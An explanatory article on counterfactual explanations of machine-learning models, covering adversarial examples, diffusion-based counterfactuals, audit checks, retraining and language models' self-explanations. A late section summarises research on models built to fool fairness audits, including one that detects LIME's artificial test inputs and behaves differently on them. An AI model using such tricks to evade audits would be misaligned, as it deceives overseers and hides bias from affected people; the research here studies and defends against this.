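The definitions also explain why the Wachter search behaves differently on photographs than on tabular data. The training pictures cover a tiny part of the space of possible pictures, and pictures of different classes are far apart. The nearest picture with a different output therefore probably lies in a region the training data didn't cover, where the model is unreliable. Tabular data has fewer features with simpler relations between them, so a small change more often produces a case that the model handles correctly.

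Freiesleben considers the difference in closeness less important. An attacker may even prefer an adversarial example that is further from the original input, because it is more likely to fool other models too. A counterfactual explanation that is further from the original than necessary can mislead. If a letter tells a woman who was refused a loan that a man with a higher income would have got it, she may think her sex counted against her, even if the higher income alone would have been enough.

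A smile detector is a harder case. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, generated counterfactual portraits for a classifier that labels faces as smiling or not, and noticed that many had higher cheekbones and redder cheeks. They photographed someone with high cheekbones who wasn't smiling, and the classifier labelled the person as smiling. Red make-up on the cheeks increased its confidence in that label.

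If software raises only the cheekbones in an unsmiling portrait until the model labels it "smiling", the altered portrait is an adversarial example, because the model is wrong: the person still isn't smiling. It is also a counterfactual if no smaller change flips the label. Freiesleben accepts this overlap and describes adversarial examples as special cases of misclassified counterfactuals, sometimes more distant from the original input.

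If the software also lifts the corners of the mouth a little, people may disagree about whether the face is smiling. There is then no agreed true label, so his definition doesn't settle whether the altered portrait is adversarial. He suggests that it might help to test whether the changed feature causally affects the right answer. Raising someone's cheekbones doesn't make them smile, so the portrait would count as adversarial even without an agreed label. But he doubts that causal models are suited to pixels.

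The overlap is useful to someone who wants to contest a decision, because the portrait with raised cheekbones shows a fault in the classifier, whereas a portrait with a real smile would show that it works.

### Why some changes look like noise

A picture contains far more numbers than a loan application. The image networks that Woods and colleagues studied take in 150,528 numbers per photograph, one for each of three colours at 224 × 224 points. Slight changes to these numbers shift the network's score for a class by roughly the sum of each change multiplied by the score's sensitivity to that number. In one ordinary network, the average sensitivity was 0.051. If every number changes by 0.0033 in whichever direction raises the score, on a scale where 1 is the difference between black and white, the score can rise by about 25.

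A much smaller shift can be enough. Suppose the correct class scores 10 and the other 999 classes score 0, which gives the correct class a confidence of 95.7%. If its score falls to 3.8 and another class's score rises to 6.2, its confidence drops to 2.9% and the network chooses the other class with 32.1% confidence. The easiest way to change such a network's decision is therefore to change almost every pixel by an amount that nobody can see. When software magnifies the change, it looks like television static.

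Researchers disagree about why networks are so sensitive to these patterns. Freiesleben reviews several explanations, including that the models are too close to weighted sums and that adversarial examples lie in regions the training data rarely reach. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued instead in a 2019 paper that the patterns do help predict the class. People don't use them and small disturbances destroy them, but training a network only for accuracy does nothing to discourage it from using them.

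Woods and colleagues combined two ways of making a network less sensitive. The first was adversarial training, in which software searches for the small alteration to a training picture that misleads the network most, and the network learns to give the original answer anyway. The second was a penalty that grows with the sensitivity of the network's scores to individual pixels. Tiny changes can then no longer add up to a different answer. An alteration that changes the answer has to be larger and involve patterns that survive small disturbances, such as outlines and stripes, which people can also see.

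They compared the networks on a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. An ordinary network labelled 92.2% of unaltered pictures correctly, but its explanations looked like static. With adversarial training alone, accuracy was 87.4% and recognisable features began to appear, but the explanations for "car" and "cat" looked much alike. With both methods, the features were clear, but accuracy fell to 68.4%. The clearest explanations therefore describe a network that makes about four times as many mistakes as the ordinary one.

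Even in robust networks, the smallest change that flipped the output was often too small to reveal much. Woods and colleagues therefore fixed the size of the change in advance and searched for the change of that size that most raised a chosen class's score. The resulting explanation shows what would make the network more confident in that class, but not where its decision changes, so it isn't strictly a counterfactual.

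One example started from a photograph of a sandwich. Pushing it towards "donut" turned a wrinkle in the bun into a hole, and pushing it towards "horse" added legs. Pushing a photograph of a cat that the network had labelled correctly further towards "cat" darkened the body but almost erased the face, which suggests that the network had not learned to use a face of that size and position.

Most readers would probably not reach that conclusion without help. Woods and colleagues, who annotated the pictures by hand, struggled at first to see why the network had labelled a dog as a frog. They eventually pointed to shading on one side of the dog's face that resembled a frog's skin.

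### Filtering an attack through a diffusion model

Jeanneret and colleagues found a way to produce readable changes without retraining the classifier. Their method, ACE, uses a diffusion model, a generator that has learned to turn noisy pictures into clean ones. It searches for an altered picture x′ that makes this total as small as possible:

loss(F(x′), y′) + λ × d(x′, x)

The loss is low when the classifier gives the desired label y′, and d is again the distance from the original picture. The new part, F, adds a little noise to the candidate and cleans it with the diffusion model before the classifier receives it. An ordinary attack adjusts the candidate for 50 steps. The cleaning removes static-like changes, so they no longer help to flip the label, and the search has to find changes that survive the cleaning, such as a raised cheek.

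The cleaning can also alter details unrelated to the decision, such as a person's hair. ACE therefore marks the areas that changed most, restores the original picture everywhere else, and uses the diffusion model to blend the two. The marked areas also show the reader where to look.

On small portraits, more than 99% of the results flipped the classifier's output for smiling or age. Success rates were lower on photographs of animals. Depending on how ACE measured distance, it succeeded in 47% or 81% of attempts to switch between zebras and sorrel horses, and in 85% or 97% for two breeds of cat.

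The age classifier had a fault much like the smile detector's. Many portraits that ACE changed from "young" to "old" had gained a frown, so Jeanneret and colleagues photographed one person without and then with a frown. The frown changed the label to "old".

Later work extended this approach. In 2024, Jeanneret and colleagues published a version that uses text-to-image models and treats the classifier as a black box. *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable* (2026) applies diffusion to graphs (data made of linked points). It also cites two image papers from 2026, one on producing counterfactuals for foundation models at scale and one on using generated counterexamples to correct classifiers that rely on misleading shortcuts.

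### Is a noise-like change an explanation?

Jeanneret and colleagues call imperceptible changes useless as explanations, because the reader sees two pictures that look identical and learns nothing about what to do differently. They also argue that unrealistic changes are ambiguous. If a strange artefact appears in a picture and the label flips, the reader can't tell whether the classifier responded to the artefact or fails on strange pictures in general. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) defines counterfactual explanations to include only changes that are meaningful to people.

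The opposing view is that an explanation should be faithful to the classifier. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, the static contains patterns that the classifier uses to make ordinary, correct predictions. The static is also the smallest change that flips the output, which is what the search was supposed to find. A diffusion model replaces this evidence with something that people expect to matter. A doctor who sees only filtered X-rays might conclude that the classifier relies on the same visible signs as a radiologist, and never learn that an invisible change would reverse its diagnosis.

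The classifier really does change its output when it receives a filtered picture, so the picture isn't false. Filtering also doesn't hide every fault. In the smile detector example, the high cheekbones remain because they look natural. Filtering removes faults that look like noise, and the reader may not need a picture to learn about those. A doctor could learn of such a fault from a sentence like "a change too small to see would also reverse this result", and could still use the filtered picture to see which visible features matter. But that sentence would be true of almost any ordinary image network, so it would be more a warning about the model than an explanation of one patient's result.

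### Can untrained people read adversarial images?

This dispute assumes that people can't make sense of raw adversarial images. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested this assumption in eight experiments, most with 200 participants. They told people that a machine had labelled each image as a familiar object or digit and asked them to guess the label. Some images were abstract patterns that a network had labelled as, say, a bagel. Others were real pictures altered to change the label.

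In the first experiment, people saw 48 patterns and, for each, chose between the network's label and a random one. They picked the network's label 74% of the time, and 98% of participants did better than chance. When participants could choose from all 48 labels, 88% still beat chance. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition may be a surprisingly reliable guide to a machine's mistakes.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that the number of people who beat chance is a poor measure of how well they did. With 48 labels, a participant needed only two matches out of 48 to count as agreeing with the network. By that measure, even blindfolded participants would have shown 45% agreement. Dujmović and colleagues recalculated the results as the average share of images on which people agreed with the network.

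| What people did | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Chose between the network's label and a random one for a pattern | 74.2% | 50% |
| Chose between the network's first and second choices for a pattern | 61.6% | 50% |
| Chose from 48 labels for a pattern | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Matched a label to one of eight static-like images | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Guessed the network's label for an altered digit | 16.0% | 11.1% |
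| Chose between two labels for a photograph with a small altered patch | 73.5% | 50% |
| Chose between two labels for an altered 3D object | 59.6% | 50% |

None of the 335 people who chose from 48 labels agreed with the network on half or more of the images. A few images accounted for much of the agreement. For example, one that the network labelled as a chain-link fence did look like one. Agreement was at or below chance on 21 of the 48 images.

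Dujmović and colleagues then tested whether people were guessing from simple cues such as colour. The network labelled one pattern, a glowing orange curve, "volcano". People had to choose between "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which all fit an orange curve about equally well. Across ten such patterns, people chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. A separate group that got random alternatives chose it 49.8% of the time. People could apparently tell roughly what kind of thing a pattern resembled, but not why the network chose one label over similar ones.

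The altered digits and photographs are closest to what a reader of an adversarial explanation would see. For digits, agreement was only about five percentage points above chance. The altered patches in photographs were easier, but some of them looked like miniature versions of the object that the network reported. People in these experiments also had to guess the label, whereas somebody who receives an explanation already knows both labels and can compare the two pictures, which might make the change easier to understand.

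Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, asked people to make the changes themselves. In the main experiment, 42 computer science students edited 50 handwritten digits that a network had misread, so that it would label them correctly. The students changed the images much more than three of the four counterfactual methods did, including the Wachter search, even when told to make the smallest possible change. Their edits produced clear examples of the correct digit. In a pilot with five students, a network had labelled a drawing of a helicopter as a mushroom. The students added rotor blades, while the methods changed a few pixels almost invisibly.

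This suggests that people wouldn't choose to show each other minimal changes. But the students didn't know what the network responded to, so their edits reflect how they think a 5 or a helicopter should look. A method that imitated these edits would produce pictures that people like, but people might learn little about the network from them.

Few studies have tested adversarial explanations on non-experts. Delaney and colleagues found only a handful of user tests of image counterfactuals of any kind by 2022, and most had serious weaknesses. In one with 26 participants, accuracy was 77.8% for people shown which regions of an image would have to differ, 74.3% for those shown ordinary highlighted regions and 71.1% for those shown no explanation, but these differences could easily be due to chance. In a much larger study, 1,150 people drew everyday objects for a classifier to identify. When the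 classifier was wrong, people said they understood it better after seeing other drawings of the object they had meant to draw. Seeing similar drawings of other objects, which is closer to a counterfactual, did not have this effect.

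## How can one check that a counterfactual explanation is true of the model?

A counterfactual explanation is a statement about what a model would do, so the direct test is to run the model on the changed case and see whether it gives the stated output. A counterfactual that passes this test is valid, but it can still give a wrong impression of the model.

### Running the model on the counterfactual

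The tester has to run the exact case described to the applicant. The Wachter search aimed slightly past the threshold and returned an income of 47.62, which the bank would approve. If the bank rounds this down to 47 in its letter, the score is 0.98, which is below the threshold, and the explanation is false. A letter that mentions only "less debt" can't be tested, because it doesn't specify a case to run. The same test works for a language model that explains its own answer, since the tester can give it the changed question.

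A method can have a high validity rate and still find nothing usable for some people. Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions*, therefore also measured coverage, the share of people who received a counterfactual made up of possible values. Ustun and colleagues' method doesn't check that categories stay consistent, so it might, for example, give someone two marital statuses. Its coverage was 100% on two datasets, but on census data it was 18% with one distance measure and 0.4% with another.

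Validity gives counterfactuals an advantage over feature weights. Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, note that a valid counterfactual always agrees with the model at the point it describes, whereas LIME and SHAP rely on a simplified copy that may not. But researchers agree on little beyond the validity test, and Stefanowski finds no clear guidelines on which measure to use for counterfactuals that pass it.

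### Proving that nothing closer exists

"If your debt had been 5, the bank would have approved your loan" is valid, with a score of 1.3. But people usually take a counterfactual to describe the smallest change that would have been enough, and meeting this one would mean paying off 10 thousand when 5 thousand would do. An auditor can show that it isn't minimal by finding one closer case that the bank would approve. Confirming that a counterfactual is minimal is much harder, because the auditor has to rule out every closer case, and even a thousand failed attempts to find one that the bank would approve don't prove that none exists.

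Less debt always raises the score in the bank's formula, so if the bank refuses this applicant with a debt of 10.01, the auditor knows it would also refuse them with any higher debt. A neural network or tree ensemble might approve a debt of 13 and refuse one of 12, so the auditor needs software that can rule out approval across whole regions of inputs.

Karimi and colleagues' method, MACE, translates the model and the distance measure into logical formulas. A solver, a program that works out whether a set of formulas can all be true together, then checks whether there is a counterfactual within a given distance. It returns either an example or a proof that none exists. Each check halves the range in which the distance to the nearest counterfactual can lie.

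Suppose we measure our applicant's changes in MADs, as before, and know that the closest counterfactual is at most 1.6 MADs away. The solver finds one within 0.8, proves that there is none within 0.4 or 0.6, and then finds one within 0.7 and another within 0.65. The smallest distance is therefore between 0.6 and 0.65 MADs. If only income changes, it must change by between 7.2 and 7.8 thousand, and the true figure is 7.5 thousand. Further queries would narrow the range as far as the auditor likes.

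MACE's counterfactuals were closer to the original input than those of the methods Karimi and colleagues compared it with, by an average of 70% on income data, 75% on credit default data and 21% on reoffending data. One of those methods picked the most similar real person who had received the other output.

An audit can also go wrong if its counterfactuals aren't minimal. Karimi and colleagues checked how often counterfactuals for a tree ensemble trained on census data changed a person's age. When MACE generated the counterfactuals, 20% changed age, and forbidding the change roughly doubled the distance to the counterfactual for those people. When the most similar real person served as the counterfactual, 92% changed age, and forbidding the change increased the distance by 246%. Two real people usually differ in age, so the second method would have greatly exaggerated how much the model relied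 on age.

Exact search has become practical for many models of tabular data. Karimi and colleagues tested MACE on networks with only two layers of ten units. *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations* (Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues, 2020) introduced an exact method for neural networks that ran about as fast as gradient-based searches on three standard datasets. For ensembles of 100 shallow trees, Khouna and colleagues found that two exact methods both proved their answers minimal for over 99% of cases within 15 minutes each. If the auditor stops these methods early, they still return the closest counterfactual found so far and a distance within which no counterfactual exists, so the auditor knows how much, at most, the explanation could overstate the necessary change.

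### What surrounds the counterfactual

Even a minimal counterfactual identifies only one point just beyond the decision boundary. Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a tree ensemble that approves applicants with an income between 40.5 and 41.5 and a debt between 13.5 and 14.5, but refuses everyone just outside those ranges. For our applicant, "income +0.5 and debt −0.5" is valid and may well be minimal. The bank would refuse someone with an income of 42 and a debt of 13, even though our applicant would naturally conclude from the explanation that the bank wants a little more income and a little less debt.

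Such pockets can form because a model has to give an output for every input, even in regions where it had no training data. *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) proposes a test for them. A counterfactual counts as justified if a continuous path that never crosses the decision boundary connects it to a correctly classified training case with the same output. A counterfactual in an isolated pocket with no such training case fails, because every path out of the pocket crosses the boundary. With the bank's original formula, every counterfactual would pass if the training data included at least one correctly approved applicant, because a straight line between two approved applicants never leaves the approved side.

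Laugel and colleagues can't check every possible path through an opaque model, so they approximate the paths with chains of closely spaced points:

1. They find the nearest correctly classified training case with the other output, and draw a sphere around the case being explained that just reaches it.
2. They generate many random cases inside the sphere, run the model on them and keep those with the other output.
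3. They link cases that lie within a small distance of each other. Any group that includes the training case is justified.
4. For the remaining groups, they extend the search outward to the next training case, and continue until each group either connects to one or stops growing. Groups that never connect are unjustified.

They ran this test around each case in five experiments. Then they took the highest-risk cases, where more than a quarter of the generated counterfactuals were unjustified, and checked the explanations three existing methods produced for those cases.

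| Data and model | Cases with unjustified counterfactuals nearby | Explanations that failed, high-risk cases only |
|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers, tree ensemble | 41% | 30–37% |
| Artificial "half-moons" data, tree ensemble | 37% | 17–33% |
| Boston housing, tree ensemble | 63% | 0–16% |
| Boston housing, support vector classifier | 29% | 0–7% |
| Reoffending, tree ensemble | 81% | 2–6% |

Most defendants in the reoffending data had an unjustified pocket nearby, but the three methods rarely chose a counterfactual inside one. The highest failure rates in the table come from the two simplest datasets and only from high-risk cases, so an ordinary applicant would probably receive an unjustified explanation less often than that.

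The test can miss a small pocket if it uses too few random cases, and it can join groups that the boundary separates if the linking distance is too large. Laugel and colleagues designed it for data with few features, and they mention early experiments in which adversarial examples seemed to pass. If that holds for images, an invisible change that switches the model's label from "cat" to "dog" would count as justified.

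A companion paper, *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019), suggests a simpler check. It measures the distance from a counterfactual to the nearest correctly classified training case with the same output, then divides it by the distance from that case to its own nearest neighbour with that output. A result far above 1 means the counterfactual is unusually isolated. In one example, two methods' counterfactuals for the same case scored 0.82 and 12.98. However, a counterfactual can be close to a real case and still be in a separate region with the same output. In another small example, 17.8% of one method's counterfactuals weren't connected to any training case.

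An unjustified counterfactual is still true of the model and could help someone contest a decision, as the portrait with raised cheekbones could. It becomes misleading when the reader generalises from it.

### Realistic or faithful?

One way to avoid such oddities is to require realistic counterfactuals, usually with the help of a generator. But as in the X-ray example, the explanation may then reflect the generator more than the model. Altmeyer and colleagues illustrate the problem with three methods of turning a 9 into a 7 for a network that classifies handwritten digits. The Wachter search changed the picture almost invisibly, the second method produced something like an adversarial example, and the third, REVISE, which searches among a generator's codes, produced a fairly convincing 7. The network was highly confident that each was a 7, so all three were valid, and validity couldn't show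 which one best represented what the network had learned about sevens.

They propose a stricter test of fidelity, which they call "faithfulness" to distinguish it from validity. First, they find out what kind of input the model itself associates with the target class. They start from random inputs and repeatedly change them in the direction that raises the model's score for that class, adding a little noise at each step. The results are samples of what the model treats as typical. They then calculate two averages:

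- implausibility = average distance from the counterfactual to real cases in the target class
- unfaithfulness = average distance from the counterfactual to the samples drawn from the model

The ECCCo method adds two penalties to the Wachter total. One is larger when the model gives the candidate a lower score for the target class, and the other is larger when the model is less certain which class the candidate belongs to. ECCCo needs no generator, so its counterfactuals should look realistic only if the model has learned what realistic cases look like.

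They tested this on California housing data with two groups of networks, one trained only to classify and the other also trained to produce realistic examples of each class. Lower numbers are better.

| Method | Ordinary networks: implausibility | Ordinary networks: unfaithfulness | Networks also trained to generate: implausibility | Networks also trained to generate: unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
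| Wachter search | 1.13 | 4.04 | 0.99 | 1.71 |
| REVISE (uses a generator) | 0.58 | 3.96 | 0.59 | 1.39 |
| ECCCo | 1.94 | 3.69 | 0.69 | 1.40 |

REVISE's counterfactuals were almost equally realistic for both groups of networks, at 0.58 and 0.59, so a reader who saw only those could not tell that the ordinary networks had learned a much less realistic picture of the data. ECCCo's counterfactuals were far less realistic for the ordinary networks, so a reader could see the problem. The two methods did about equally well on the networks that had learned realistic examples, so the conflict between plausibility and fidelity depends partly on the model.

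The evidence that ECCCo is more faithful is weaker than the evidence that generators can hide differences between models. On the ordinary networks, ECCCo's unfaithfulness score was only about 7% lower than REVISE's, and on handwritten digits the differences were even smaller. The test also gives ECCCo an advantage, because ECCCo favours explanations that do well on the same scores used to generate the samples it is judged against.

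The measure gives strange results for the bank's formula. The formula's score keeps rising with income and falling with debt, so the samples would drift towards the highest income and lowest debt that the software allows. "Income 200, debt 0" would then count as more faithful than "income 47.5, debt 15", although only the second shows where the decision changes. The measure therefore tests whether a counterfactual resembles a typical approved applicant according to the model, rather than whether it correctly describes the boundary. Altmeyer and colleagues also acknowledge that the measure depends on the choice of distance and doesn't work for tree ensembles, which have no gradients. Implausibility is also only a distance, and it may not match people's judgments of what looks realistic.

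Another approach is to change the model so that its faithful counterfactuals are also realistic. In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) generate counterfactuals while training a network, and adjust the network to score real members of the target class higher than the generated ones. They also use half-finished counterfactuals as adversarial examples and train the network to resist them. If applicants can't change a feature, such as age, the training doesn't penalise counterfactuals for leaving it at an unrealistic value, which encourages the network to rely on other features.

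On three of four real tabular datasets, this reduced the average distance between counterfactuals and real cases by about 10%, and on the fourth it made no clear difference. A second measure, which compares the counterfactuals with the real cases as whole groups, improved by between 25% and 63% on all four. The effect was less consistent for people who can't change their age, whose counterfactuals became 66% closer on one credit dataset but 18% more distant on another. Like Woods and colleagues' method, this one can't explain a model already in use.

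### After the model is retrained

An explanation that passes every test today may no longer be true if the bank updates its model next month. Suppose retraining lowers the weight on income from 0.04 to 0.039. An applicant with an income of 47.5 and a debt of 15 now scores 0.95, so the bank would refuse the loan, even though its letter said it would have approved it.

Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, measured how often counterfactuals generated for one neural network fail on nearly identical networks. For each of six datasets, they trained a network and generated counterfactuals for it with several methods. They then trained 100 more networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and another 100 that were each trained with one case removed from the data. The invalidation rate is how often these new networks gave a counterfactual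 a different output from the original network's.

The table gives the rates for different starting weights. HELOC is a set of home-equity credit applications, and the Seizure data are used to detect epileptic seizures.

| Method | German credit | Taiwanese credit | HELOC | Seizure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest by straight-line distance | 56% | 72% | 61% | 77% |
| Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype method | 40% | 53% | 34% | 54% |
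| Search among a generator's codes | 35% | 20% | 15% | 11% |
| Stable Neighbor Search | 6% | 4% | 0% | 13% |

The highest rate, 94%, came from a method borrowed from adversarial attacks and applied to the seizure data. Removing one training case also invalidated many explanations, including 36% of the counterfactuals that were closest by straight-line distance on the German credit data. A counterfactual this fragile can be true of one particular network, but it seems to describe an accident of training more than any pattern in the data.

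For the bank's formula, moving further past the boundary helps. An income of 50 would still score 1.05 after the retraining, so the applicant would still be approved. Earlier research had recommended larger changes for this reason. Black and colleagues show that this reasoning fails for networks, where moving away from one part of the boundary can bring the applicant closer to another. They prove that this can happen even with a single hidden layer. In their experiments, distance explained 17% of the variation in invalidation rates on HELOC and 6% or less on the other datasets.

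Their remedy, Stable Neighbor Search, starts from a valid counterfactual and looks nearby for a case where the model is confident and its output changes slowly as the input changes. They prove a limit on how much retraining only the network's last layer can change the model's sensitivity to its inputs near such a case. This suggests that the boundary will move less there, but it doesn't guarantee that the counterfactual will still be valid after retraining. Searching directly for slow changes in output would take too much computation, so the software runs the model at ten points on a straight line from an input of all zeros to the candidate, and looks for a candidate that raises the sum of the outputs.

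The counterfactuals with lower invalidation rates are also farther from the original input. In the German credit data, the average distance rose from 4.49 for the closest counterfactuals to 6.23 after Stable Neighbor Search. On HELOC it rose from 0.11 to 1.71, a roughly fifteenfold increase. So an explanation can show where the present boundary is or remain valid under similar models, but often not both. A bank could state which of these it has chosen, for example by telling an applicant either that "the lowest income we would have accepted today is 47.5" or that "an income of 50 would probably still be enough after our next update".

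These experiments changed the networks very little. Larger changes, such as new data from a different economic period or a new network design, could invalidate more explanations, but Black and colleagues didn't test them. Stefanowski warns that explanations can become outdated as data and models change, and that existing measures mostly assess them at a single moment. His group has tried tracking over time the changes that a method recommends to groups of similar people. If the recommendation for a group suddenly changes direction, the decision boundary near that group has probably moved.

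### Models designed to pass an audit

The failures so far could all be accidents, but a model's owner could also deliberately make counterfactuals mislead an auditor. One fairness test takes the men and women a bank has refused and compares how much each group would have to change to get approved. If the average change (the distance to a counterfactual) is about the same for both groups, the model appears to treat them equally.

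Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, trained networks that pass this test but still favour one group. The manipulation works because the Wachter search and similar methods tend to stop short of the closest counterfactual. Starting from an applicant's real record, the search ends at a distant counterfactual for both groups, but slightly altering the record of someone in the favoured group leads it to a much closer one. In one example, adding half a year to a male applicant's age was enough. The model's owner could quietly make this alteration for favoured applicants, who would then be told to change less to get a favourable decision.

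The largest effect was in a model that predicts violent crime in US communities. A community rated high-risk might be refused funding, so it would want a low-risk rating. With the Wachter search, the average distance to a low-risk rating was 35.7 for majority-Black communities and 35.3 for the others, so an auditor would have seen almost no difference. After the small alteration, the average for the favoured communities was 1.8, about one-twentieth as far. Across four search methods and two datasets, the alteration made the favoured group's counterfactuals between 1.8 and 20.1 times closer.

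Other checks wouldn't necessarily have revealed the problem. The manipulated networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones, and in the crime data their counterfactuals were only slightly less realistic before the alteration and more realistic after it. The auditor received counterfactuals that were valid but not minimal. A much closer one existed for the favoured communities, and an exact search would have found it. Proof of minimality can therefore guard against deception as well as error, and Slack and colleagues call for methods that guarantee it. However, their networks had four layers of 200 units, far larger than those on which Karimi and colleagues tested MACE.

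They tested three defences on the crime data:

- **Adding random noise to the record before the search.** This reduced the favoured group's advantage from 20.1 times to 1.2 times. The manipulated network's accuracy also fell, from 80.9% to 75.3%. Noise affects only the auditor's search, so an honest owner's model would presumably keep its accuracy.
- **Searching over fewer features.** As the researchers reduced the number from 99 to 59, the manipulation stopped producing cheap counterfactuals, with little effect on accuracy. But an auditor who leaves a feature out of the search can't discover that the model relies on it.
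- **Using a smaller model.** A network with a quarter as many internal weights gave the favoured group a much smaller advantage, but accuracy fell from 80% to 72%.

The manipulation assumes that the owner knows which search method the auditor will use. An auditor could keep the method secret, but Slack and colleagues note that regulators often publish their tests so that companies know how to comply. The researchers leave open whether a model designed to fool one method would also fool another.

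### Who can run each check

The person who receives an explanation is usually the least able to test it.

| Check | Applicant | Auditor who can run the model | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | Only with a trial form or a new application | Yes | Yes |
| Minimality | No | Can disprove it by finding a closer case | Can prove it for many models |
| Justification | No | Only with the training data as well | Yes |
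| Altmeyer and colleagues' unfaithfulness score | No | Rarely, because it needs gradients | Yes, for neural networks |
| Survival after retraining | No | Only after each update | Yes, by training similar models in advance |
| Hidden cheaper counterfactuals | No | Partly, by searching from altered records | Yes, but may want to hide them |

Applicants can at least check the facts about themselves. If the bank writes "if your debt had been 10 instead of 15" and the real debt was 9, the decision rested on a mistake, even if the counterfactual is true of the model. To test the counterfactual itself, applicants must be able to enter different figures and see the result. A bank could provide an online form for this at little cost, although the form would also make the model easier to game.

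An auditor who can run the model can keep a sample of the bank's old letters and retest every counterfactual in them after each update. This measures the invalidation rate without access to the training process. But the auditor can't prove that a counterfactual is minimal for an opaque model with many features, because the proof requires the model's internal rules or weights.

Auditors also have to trust that the model treats their tests like ordinary applications. *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that predicted reoffending purely from race for realistic records, but used an irrelevant feature when it detected the artificial records that LIME generates. LIME ranked the irrelevant feature as the most important in every case. A bank's model could likewise treat counterfactuals that look artificial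 differently from real applications. An auditor can guard against this by looking for real applicants whose details match a counterfactual, such as an income of 40 and a debt of 10, and checking whether the bank approved them.

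## Can language models give accurate counterfactuals about themselves?

A person who doubts a chatbot's answer can ask it what would have changed that answer. Suppose a doctor describes a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135, and the chatbot rates his risk of heart disease as high. The doctor asks what would have made the rating low, and the chatbot replies, "If his blood pressure were 110, I would have predicted low risk." This is a self-explanation, a language model's own account of why it gave an answer. It has the same form as the bank's "with a debt of 10", but the chatbot did not find it by searching. It wrote the sentence as it writes any other text, without first checking what it would predict for a patient with a blood pressure of 110.

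To test the reply, the doctor has to enter the changed patient description in a new conversation, because the old one already contains the claim that the answer would be "low risk", and the model may repeat it.

### Valid or minimal, but rarely both

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, ran this test on seven models and also measured how far each counterfactual was from the closest valid one. Exact search can't yet handle networks this large, so they built three data sets small enough to test each model on every possible case. The income data, for example, combine 80 ages with 24 levels of education to make 1,920 imaginary people. Each model predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000, and its answers together mapped its decision boundary.

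In one of the other two tasks, the models judged whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, given its floor area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. In the other, they judged whether a patient had heart disease, given age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol. The researchers then asked each model for a counterfactual for every case and looked up the result on the map.

They measured distance by expressing the change in each feature as a share of that feature's full range and averaging the shares. The excess distance is how much further the model's counterfactual lies from the original case than the closest valid one does. If the bank's applicants had incomes from 0 to 100 and debts from 0 to 50, the closest counterfactual for our applicant would be an income of 47.5. That changes income by 0.075 of its range and leaves debt unchanged, so the distance is 0.0375. "With an income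 of 80" would also be valid, at a distance of 0.20, so its excess distance would be about 0.16.

OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, overshot by this much on average in the income task and by far more in the other two.

| Results for o3 | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, when asked freely | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Excess distance, when asked freely | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
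| Excess distance of valid answers, when asked for the smallest change | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Found the exact minimum, when asked freely | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Found the exact minimum, when asked for the smallest change | 26% | 24% | 18% |

When o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one worth more than $1.5 million, 46% of the time it chose the largest house in the data, which had five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. The model would have valued that house above the threshold, but readers learn almost nothing from this answer about where the threshold is.

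When the researchers asked the seven models for the smallest change, the models made the opposite mistake. Most of their edits on the income task were too small to cross the boundary, so average validity fell from 97% to 36%. For o3, validity fell to around 40%. No model found the exact minimum in more than 32% of cases on any data set. The pattern held for Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, when the researchers reworded the request in twenty ways or measured distance differently.

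Mayne and colleagues then tested whether the counterfactuals failed because the model's decision boundary shifted with the wording of the prompt. They gave Llama 3.3 70B the income task in 50 different wordings. Its predictions varied only in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91% of the counterfactuals that had originally failed also failed under all 50 wordings.

Arithmetic wasn't the main obstacle either, at least for the models that reason in writing. They correctly picked which of four houses was closest to a given one at least 98% of the time, compared with between 58% and 72% for the other models.

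Models seem to fail at this task because they don't predict their own answers. Mayne and colleagues read 30 samples of the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 70B wrote while looking for minimal changes to houses. The reasoning compared distances correctly but never addressed whether the model would change its own answer, and it often described the boundary as if it belonged to another model. Explicitly instructing the model to predict its own answers raised its validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%. Mayne and colleagues point out that standard training never rewards a model for predicting what it would answer in another conversation, so training does little to develop this ability.

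Models do better when the change that would flip their answer is obvious. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten open models to edit texts so that the models' own labels would change. One task was to judge whether a film review was positive, and replacing "dull" with "engaging" will often flip that label. The smallest Llama model, with 1 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), flipped its own label in 4% of cases, and the largest, with 70 billion, did so in 89%. Across all the models and tasks, each doubling in size was associated with a rise of about 12 percentage points in the share of labels flipped.

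Most edits also stayed close to the original text. This is consistent with the results for the houses, because Kalyvas and colleagues measured how similar the edited texts were to the originals, not how far they were from the smallest edit that would have worked. Nobody can find that smallest edit by trying every possible text.

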